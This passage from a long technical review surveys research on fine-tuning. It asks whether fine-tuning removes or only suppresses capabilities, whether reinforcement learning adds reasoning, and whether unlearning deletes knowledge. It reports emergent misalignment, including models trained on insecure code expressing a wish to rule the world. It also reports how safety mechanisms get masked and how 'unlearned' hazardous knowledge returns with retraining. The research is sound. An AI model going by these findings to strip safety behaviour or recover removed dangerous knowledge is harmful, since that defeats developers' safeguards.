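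The second method Chen and colleagues analysed needs no safety data. It keeps the parameters within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their old values. The safety loss then rises by at most $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the maximum rate at which that loss can change near the old values. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, this preserved the earlier training but held back learning of the new task more than mixing in safety data did.

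When researchers mixed in examples to protect a model's earlier training, the examples closest to the original data worked best. With identical prompts, answers from GPT-4, which had also written the original answers, protected that training better than answers from an older OpenAI model. But the "safety" data in these experiments were general instructions about tasks such as summarising and reasoning, so the results show how to preserve earlier training in general and apply to refusals only by analogy.

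Fine-tuning on good examples can also repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5%. Some researchers describe safety training as a thin wrapper around what the model learned in pretraining, partly because fine-tuning can make a model better or worse so quickly.

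### Reasons, variety and similarity

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right. Their main evidence is that training on examples of good behaviour alone reduced misbehaviour only to 15%, while training on examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. Differences in the number of examples don't explain this, because some comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. The results from the advice data also support this conclusion. Claude rewrote each answer in the last step of preparing those data to make it fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

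But rewriting may have changed an answer's advice, tone and level of detail as well as its reasons. The researchers did not test answers that gave the same good advice without the reasons, so it is safer to credit better answers in general than the reasons in them. Prompt quality mattered much less. Leaving out the step that improved the prompts raised the rate only to 2%, which could be due to chance.

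The evidence that variety helps is cleaner, but the effect is smaller. Kutasov and colleagues started with reinforcement learning environments in which users make harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model did not need and more varied system messages. Behaviour on the honeypots then improved faster. The model may have learned that its safety training applies whether or not tools are present. Claude 4 had not learned this from its chat data.

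Similarity between training and test is harder to judge, because things that look different to people may be similar inside a model, and vice versa. The transcripts that looked most like the honeypots helped least for their size, and models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to rule the world, which seems unrelated. The model's internal states may show a closer resemblance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifted these states in similar directions for training prompts and for unrelated test questions. The states that the test questions produced before fine-tuning could also be used to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) likewise explains the spread of misalignment by the similarity of internal representations. Both studies examined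 only the spread of bad behaviour, but if these findings hold for good behaviour as well, developers could estimate where safety training will carry over before they run it.

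## Does fine-tuning remove a capability or suppress it?

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses capabilities rather than removing them. In models small enough to analyze in detail, abilities that no longer showed in the answers were usually still present internally, and a little more training brought them back. But training with a high learning rate could destroy them. In models with about 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning also left most of the internal mechanisms for facts and toxic language in place. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add reasoning abilities that the base model lacked.

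### Three tests

Researchers can test whether a fine-tuned model still has an ability it no longer shows by trying other prompts. If any prompt brings out the ability, the model still has it. For example, researchers have recovered text memorised in pretraining from models that developers had tuned not to repeat it. Failed attempts are only weak evidence that the ability is gone, because nobody can try every prompt.

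Bad scoring can also make the results of a behavioural test misleading. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently and that automatic judges are unreliable on such answers. The choice of benchmark or judge could change the conclusion about how fine-tuning affected safety.

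Researchers can also look inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information, such as the answer to a question, from the activations of one layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also have learned to work out the answer itself, so researchers need to try the same probe on a model that never had the ability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge care about what the presence of information in a network proves. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

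The last test is to retrain the model on the lost ability and count the training steps until it returns. If it returns much faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, most of the underlying mechanism probably survived. The comparison model should have similar related skills, because these can also speed up learning, just as a Spanish speaker can learn Portuguese quickly without ever having known it.

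### What counts as a capability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, applied all three tests to models whose abilities they had put there themselves. Their definition of a capability doesn't depend on what the model outputs. They split each input $x$ into an identifier, which names the task, and the data $x_d$ on which to perform it. A capability $C$ is a function $f_C$ that gives the right answer for the data. The model $M$ has the capability if, for every input whose identifier names $C$, some layer $l$ satisfies

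$$\text{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)$$

where $\text{Read}_l$ is a linear readout from that layer. A model that works out the right answer in its third layer and overwrites it in its sixth therefore still has the capability. The definition also applies only to a stated range of inputs. An 8-bit adder can add, but only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

Under this definition, fine-tuning could delete $f_C$, or it could make the model rely more on some other capability. It could also leave $f_C$ alone and add a small function $g$ on top, so that the model outputs $g(f_C(x_d))$. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a "wrapper".

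### Counting one letter by counting another

Their first model needed no pretraining because they built it with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The program counted how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b* instead.

In some of the training strings, the number of *b*s exceeded the number of *a*s by a constant, so a model could count the *a*s and add the constant instead of counting the *b*s. If the constant is 1, this shortcut gives the right answer for "cabdbab", which has two *a*s and three *b*s. But for "abbcbb", which has one *a* and four *b*s, it gives 2 instead of 4.

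The table shows how often the fine-tuned model counted the *b*s correctly, at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Training strings with the constant gap | Accuracy on strings with the gap | Accuracy on strings without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.9% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 39.3% |
| All | 98.3% | 0.2% |

When every training string had the gap, the model learned only the shortcut. A developer who tested it only on strings like those in training would have concluded that it could count *b*s, but the model's attention still went to the *a*s and almost never to the *b*s. The wrapper was also so small that when the researchers set a single parameter to zero, the model's accuracy at counting *a*s rose by more than 60 points.

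A training set in which half the strings lacked the gap was enough for the model to learn to count *b*s properly, but the model still attended to the *a*s.

### Pruning, probing and revival

A compiled program is an unusual neural network, so Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with a trained one, a transformer with about 3 million parameters. They trained it on strings of *a*, *b* and *c* generated by a formal grammar, a set of rules for building strings. The model learned five tasks that involved counting letters or finding their positions. They then fine-tuned it only to count *b*s. They varied the share of counting questions in pretraining that were about *b*s, from 0.1% to 30%.

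If *b* had been rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning data contained the constant gap, the model again appeared to lose the ability to count *a*s. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of this ability and made the model worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the layers.

To test relearning, the researchers trained the fine-tuned models to count *a*s again. The ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if it had been rare. A comparison model that had first learned to count *b*s needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. That is not much more than 3,000, so the pruning and probing results are better evidence for the cases where the model relied most on the wrapper.

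The researchers also changed the token that named the task in the prompt. Pretraining had used several special tokens for the same counting task, but fine-tuning used only one. The model could no longer count *a*s when given that token, but it still counted them perfectly when given one of the others, as long as *b* had been common in pretraining. Finally, the researchers trained the model to give wrong counts of *a* to try to destroy the ability, but the ability came back about as quickly as before.

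### When an ability does disappear

These results depend on a low learning rate. After the researchers fine-tuned the compiled model at a rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in the table, further training did not restore its original way of counting. A second compiled model, which found the fifth-largest letter in a string by first sorting the letters, was easier to disrupt. Fine-tuning damaged its sorting step at all but the lowest of the four learning rates.

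Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "rarely alters" the underlying capabilities. This is fair for the conditions they had in mind, because practitioners usually fine-tune at a tenth to a thousandth of the pretraining learning rate. But enough change to the parameters can remove a capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that models did worse on known facts after fine-tuning on new ones, and this may be partly because some of the known facts were removed rather than suppressed.

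### Stories without a twist

To check their findings on ordinary language, Jain and colleagues pretrained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by larger models. Each story came with instructions, which could ask for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. The researchers then used three methods to fine-tune the models to stop writing twists. All three filtered out every story with a twist, and two also put the instruction to write a twist in front of stories that had none. One of these two added the instruction, and the other used it to replace the instruction to use foreshadowing.

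They then trained the models on stories with twists again. The table shows the share of generated stories that contained a twist, as measured by a classifier that was right 92% of the time. The comparison model's pretraining data contained no stories with twists.

| Fine-tuning | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
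| Filtered, instruction added | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtered, instruction swapped | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| None (no twists in pretraining) | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

With the added instruction, the fine-tuned model wrote no more twists than one never trained on any, yet it relearned them faster. Filtering alone barely suppressed them. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, so the differences between the three methods may be noise. The loss on stories with twists is firmer evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the comparison model. Probes also found almost as much information about twists in the models after fine-tuning as before it, at least with the lower learning rate.

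### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Jain and colleagues chose what to build into their models. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had to find the relevant parts in an existing language model, GPT-2 Medium, before they could see what DPO did to them. They looked in the feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum:

$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i \text{act}(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

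Here $x$ is the model's internal state at one token. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it responds, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the state. The activation function $\text{act}$ leaves positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to values near zero.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The closest matches raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the state in the last layer lowered the toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305 on an automatic scale, so the vector helps produce toxic text.

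The researchers then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while the model's fluency hardly changed. The parameters hardly changed either. Every part of the network, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO.

DPO changed how strongly the toxic neurons responded. Suppose, for example, that before DPO a prompt produced a state with $x\cdot k_i=3$. The neuron then added its toxic vector at about three times its normal length. If DPO shifts the state so that $x\cdot k_i=-1$, the activation is about −0.16, and the vector is still there but has almost no effect. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to a very large number of tiny changes in earlier layers. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors rather than removing them, and suspect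 the KL penalty is the reason.

### Larger models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a team that included Lee found this explanation incomplete. Using activation patching, they ran the original model with the activations of chosen neurons set to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked only by quieting toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did.

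| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the effect in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama. Most of the effect came from small shifts in activation across all the feed-forward neurons. Roughly half of these shifts raised toxicity and half lowered it, but the net result was a reduction. The four groups in the last column contain the neurons whose shifts lowered toxicity, either because their value vectors pointed towards it and they became less active, or because their value vectors pointed away from it and they became more active. The groups exclude every neuron whose shift raised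 toxicity, so a large effect is partly due to how the neurons were selected.

The value vectors before and after DPO again had a similarity of 0.99, so the toxic vectors remain in the larger models too. However, deleting a few neurons would not remove the toxicity.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared factual knowledge in base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked the models to judge whether statements were true, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While a model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal state at one token and one layer with the state from the true statement. If the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that location held relevant information. In the Llama family, the maps of these locations for the base and fine-tuned versions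 correlated at about 0.98 or more.

When Du and colleagues inserted states from the base model into the fine-tuned model, they worked there too, but states from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. The fine-tuned model could therefore still use the old representations of facts but had also developed new ones.

The base and chat versions of Llama also represented truth in nearly the same way. A probe trained to separate true from false statements in the base version was about as accurate on the chat version as a probe trained on the chat version. Their accuracy differed by less than 4 points across six datasets. However, the statements were short and simple, and a fact can become harder to recall even if its location in the model stays the same.

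Refusal was different, because fine-tuning apparently built most of the mechanism for it from scratch. Base Llama refused 21% of harmful requests, and the chat version refused 98%. For each version, Du and colleagues found a direction in the internal states that separated harmful from harmless requests. Adding the chat version's own direction to its states made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. A version with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was in between, refusing 85% of harmless requests when the base model's direction was added.

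Later training can also suppress what safety training added. According to *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), models that became less safe after reasoning training still have their safety mechanisms, but strongly activated reasoning mechanisms mask them. Removing the components related to reasoning fully restored the models' safety behaviour. Fine-tuning on helpful data disturbed privacy features in Llama-3-8B, and these may also be masked rather than lost, but nobody has tested whether they can be restored in the same way.

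### Does fine-tuning only teach style?

If fine-tuning leaves most of a model's knowledge from pretraining in place, it may mainly teach the model how to present that knowledge. Zhou, Liu and colleagues called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in their 2023 paper, *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference training. In 43% of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's.

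Lin, Ravichander and colleagues supported the hypothesis the same year in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They compared the next-token choices of base and fine-tuned models and found that the two agreed at most positions. The differences were mainly in stylistic tokens, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. With a fixed prompt containing three example answers, strong base models came close to their fine-tuned versions. Yang and colleagues cite a similar finding for safety, that aligned models differ from base models mainly in the first few tokens of an answer.

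The evidence has weaknesses. Human preference is a poor measure of ability, because raters reward style and often miss errors. Counting the tokens that changed also understates small but important differences. Two answers may share 99% of their words and still reach opposite conclusions because one contains "not".

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx replied more directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They varied the number of fine-tuning examples and measured accuracy on tests with right answers. A handful of examples was enough to teach the style, but accuracy in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising with more examples. Fine-tuning can also teach new facts, as it did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. The hypothesis therefore describes only what a small amount of fine-tuning does.

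### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes models much better at mathematics and programming. The gain could come from new abilities or from more reliable use of old ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then for that problem

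$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average is 96%. The trained model's average is only 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

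Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily.

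The base models solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. For two competition problems, the trained model's solutions were also about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (fine-tuned on that model's chains of thought) solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. Fine-tuning can therefore add reasoning ability when the training data contain reasoning that the base model would not have produced.

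### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

With enough attempts, a model can be right by luck. Answers in AIME, a math competition used in one of the tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The programming results followed the same pattern, and it's almost impossible to pass a full set of program tests by guessing.

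*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites two replies from 2025 that found this insufficient. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model simple string operations, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two of them. The model could then handle combinations it had not seen, including ones with more than two operations. Combining known operations in new ways is arguably a new skill, though the model had learned the operations themselves in earlier training.

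Work from late 2026 mostly supports Yue and colleagues for typical training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts, although its average success rate on a single attempt was only 23.5%. Most of the gain from short training came from better answer formatting, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

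Researchers limit how many tokens a model may write, so a base model can fail a problem simply because it reaches the limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain from reinforcement learning as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. Such gains were rare. Reinforcement learning mostly helped models finish within the limit and answer reliably. This standard is lenient, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, so the rarity of these gains is good evidence against new knowledge. But the test leaves out problems on which the base model did not finish all eight attempts, and reinforcement learning may have added some new abilities there.

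### At the edge of what the base model can do

The dispute is partly about what "already in the base model" means. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. If the base model would give an answer only once in a billion attempts, it can't produce that answer in practice.

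Reinforcement learning needs a success to reward, so it can't directly train a model to give an answer it almost never produces. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing a right answer. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%, so nearly every group has no right answer to reinforce. But practice on easier problems may raise the model's success rate on a harder one from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and it can then be trained on the harder problem too.

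This would explain why results differ so much between experiments. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a tentative consensus that reinforcement learning makes a model choose its good answers more often where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of the base model's competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that reinforcement learning adds a few decisions they would not otherwise make.

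Yue and colleagues' results apply to the training methods of early 2025. With all six algorithms they compared, the trained model's accuracy in a single attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's accuracy in 256 attempts, so none came close to making full use of the base model's abilities. They thought longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps might lead to new abilities. Developers have since moved in that direction, but researchers have published few comparable tests of the resulting models against their base models.

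## Can any training remove knowledge from a model?

Training can remove knowledge if it rebuilds much of the model, but ordinary fine-tuning has not done so reliably. "Unlearning", which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, usually leaves most of that knowledge in the parameters, where further training can bring it back. Developers get a more lasting result by training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs, or by leaving the unwanted text out of pretraining. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt.

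### Why developers want removal

One reason to remove knowledge from a model is legal. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 17 of the GDPR and the California Delete Act, which require organisations to erase personal data on request. A model trained to withhold someone's phone number may still store it.

The other reason to remove knowledge is that refusal training leaves dangerous technical knowledge in the model, for example about biological weapons. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind would like to remove such capabilities altogether, but they wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that this "has so far remained elusive technically" and might damage too many beneficial uses.

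*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular training examples, and reserves "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Someone who wants an address erased is asking for untraining, while a developer who wants a model to know nothing about biological weapons needs unlearning, because no collection of examples will contain every relevant text.

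### A model that never saw the data

For both aims, researchers usually judge success by comparison with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, sometimes called an oracle. Repeating pretraining for every deletion request would be far too expensive, so they look for a cheaper way to get the same result.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal version of this standard for a single fact:

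$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ is the set of parameters after training, and $U(\theta)$ is the set after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and both years seem equally likely beforehand. $I$ would be 1 bit if someone could always work out the year from the parameters, and 0 if the parameters gave no help. The standard therefore applies to what the parameters contain, regardless of what the model outputs.

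Nobody can compute $I$ for a real model, and the definition makes sense only for facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model may also deduce a deleted fact from others it retains. If training removes the fact that Ben is Ana's brother but leaves the fact that he is her parents' only son, the model can still name him as her brother. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), the Eval-DU benchmark tests for this kind of deduction.

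### Three ways to unlearn

Most methods use two collections of text, a forget set with examples of the unwanted knowledge and a retain set with examples of what the model should keep. The simplest method trains the model to predict the forget set badly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta)=-\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ are the ordinary next-token losses on the two sets, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. This method is called gradient difference, or gradient ascent if $\alpha$ is zero. The forget loss has no upper limit, which is the method's weakness. Cutting a token's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 adds 4.6 to the loss, and another hundredfold cut adds another 4.6. Further damage therefore keeps improving the objective long after the model has stopped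 producing the text.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer. It resembles DPO without a chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\rho)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the log-ratio from DPO, with the original model as the reference. At the start $\rho$ is 0, and NPO pushes the probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. As $\rho$ falls, the push weakens to $2\sigma(\beta\rho)$ times its original strength. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\rho=-30$, that is about 9%, so NPO slows down where gradient ascent would carry on. A related method uses DPO itself, with "I don't know" as the chosen answer.

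Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal states instead of its outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the internal state at a chosen layer for text $x$, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's state, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its length. Later layers receive something close to noise when the text is about the unwanted subject, and the second term keeps the states as they were for all other text.

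### Protecting other knowledge

The retain term, which protects fluency and unrelated knowledge, doesn't always work well. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on several models. The table shows results for four of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The target was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The related questions covered harmless virology, college biology and computer security.

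| Method | Relative fall in accuracy, hazardous questions | Relative fall in accuracy, related questions | Perplexity of general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 55% | 57% | roughly 1,000 times higher |
| Gradient difference | 55% | 59% | roughly 100 times higher |
| NPO | 29% | 16% | 1.1 times higher |
| RMU | 48% | 28% | unchanged |

Gradient ascent, which has no retain term, severely damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text, and gradient difference, which has one, did only somewhat better. NPO and RMU barely affected performance on general text but still harmed performance on neighbouring subjects, which a test using only general text would not detect.

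Stronger protection for the knowledge a model should keep can also prevent unlearning. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B invented personal records, then used NPO to make it unlearn some of them. Its recall score for those records fell from 0.78 to 0.52. When they added a KL penalty on the retain set, the score fell only to 0.74, so the model forgot almost nothing.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

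Retraining is a common test of whether knowledge is only hidden, but retraining on a forgotten fact may teach it again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157 questions. After making the model unlearn all five, they retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. The facts were meant to be independent, so that learning the year of one event wouldn't reveal the year of another. If accuracy on the fifth part returned, the model must still have stored those facts. As a check, they repeated the retraining with random birthdays that a model had never learned. It scored at most 31% on the untaught part, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

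The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger kept the unlearning mild enough that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. Their measure was

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

where both accuracies are for the fifth part. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. The measure makes no allowance for guessing. If the original model scored 60%, one with no knowledge at all would have a rate of 42%, and a rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 53%. That is still about four-fifths of the original model's lead over guessing.

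The retain term does not explain why the facts survived. In one test, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other knowledge dropped to 25%, yet the forgotten facts still came back.

Unlearning sometimes worked better on facts learned in fine-tuning. After Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so the first two methods may have removed most of these facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. They tested only one such dataset, but the result suggests that benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then test unlearning on them may overstate how well a method removes knowledge from pretraining.

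A low recovery rate wouldn't prove removal, because a model could hide each fact in a separate way. To gauge this problem, the researchers built a model that hid certain birthdays while still giving similar ones. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the method can detect fairly selective hiding. The method doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

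### Newer benchmarks

Earlier benchmarks mostly examined the model's answers. TOFU uses the biographies of 200 invented authors and compares the unlearned model's answer probabilities with those of a model that was never trained on the biographies. MUSE uses news and books, and its measures include verbatim recall, knowledge, privacy leakage and general usefulness. WMDP measures accuracy on questions about hazardous topics. A single question may not distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that has lost the knowledge.

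K-Bench adds other ways to test whether a model still has the knowledge. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning invented personal records. The model labelled "Never saw the records" was trained only on the records that the other models were supposed to keep.

| Version | Recall in its own words | Picks the right detail from four | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
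| Gradient ascent | near 0 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | near 0 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.90–0.91 |
| "I don't know" as chosen answer | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Never saw the records | – | 0.11 | – |

The last model did worse than guessing, so the four-way test has some bias, but far too little to explain the gap between 0.11 and 0.95. Even gradient ascent, which left the model useless, did not bring the score down to the standard. These facts were added by fine-tuning, which should have made them easier to remove.

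Yu and colleagues then tested twenty published methods on three models, and none demonstrably removed the records. Only one approach selectively stopped the leaks, and it did not change the parameters. It recognises questions about the listed people and replaces their names with noise before the model processes those questions. Someone with a copy of the parameters could skip that step.

A broken model can also appear to have forgotten. When Yu and colleagues ran the unlearned models as agents with search tools, the Llama model trained to say "I don't know" failed to follow the agent format in 98% of runs. It therefore leaked almost nothing, although it could still pick the right detail 95% of the time. Ataee and Triantafillou saw something similar when they retrained their models briefly. Models that unlearning had broken regained at most 1 percentage point of accuracy on the hazardous questions,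 while the RMU model regained 27. If the broken models were at the 25% expected from guessing, the original accuracy was about 56%, and the RMU model had lost about 27 points, roughly as many as it regained.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the same fast recovery on TOFU after gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training. Its own method resisted retraining better but fell short of a model retrained without the data.

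Inspecting a model's internals can't yet reliably confirm that knowledge has been removed either. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much unlearning changed the parameters' sensitivity to different texts. For DPO, the change was more than twice as large on related harmless text as on the target text, though accuracy on related questions fell by only 7%. Across the 12 methods, selectivity measured this way had almost no correlation with selectivity measured by accuracy. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) recommends using internal audits alongside behavioural tests, but warns against treating the audits as proof of deletion.

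### Training a fresh model on the outputs

A model can retain knowledge in its parameters even when its outputs nearly match those of a model that never had it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same size, the oracle, on the English text only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's token probabilities on both languages until the two nearly matched. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle, which showed that its parameters still held a good deal of Korean.

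A second student started from random parameters and copied the same oracle. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both students produced the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed came from the old parameters.

Developers don't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. A fresh student trained on this model's outputs (distillation) was much harder to retrain than the unlearned model itself, and in some cases nearly as hard as the oracle. However, the teacher's performance limited the student's. When the researchers used RMU to remove multiplication and division, the teacher was left with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep. Training the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens on the forget set left it with 80%, and distillation worked better from that teacher.

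Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining, so the researchers also tried resetting the model partly:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

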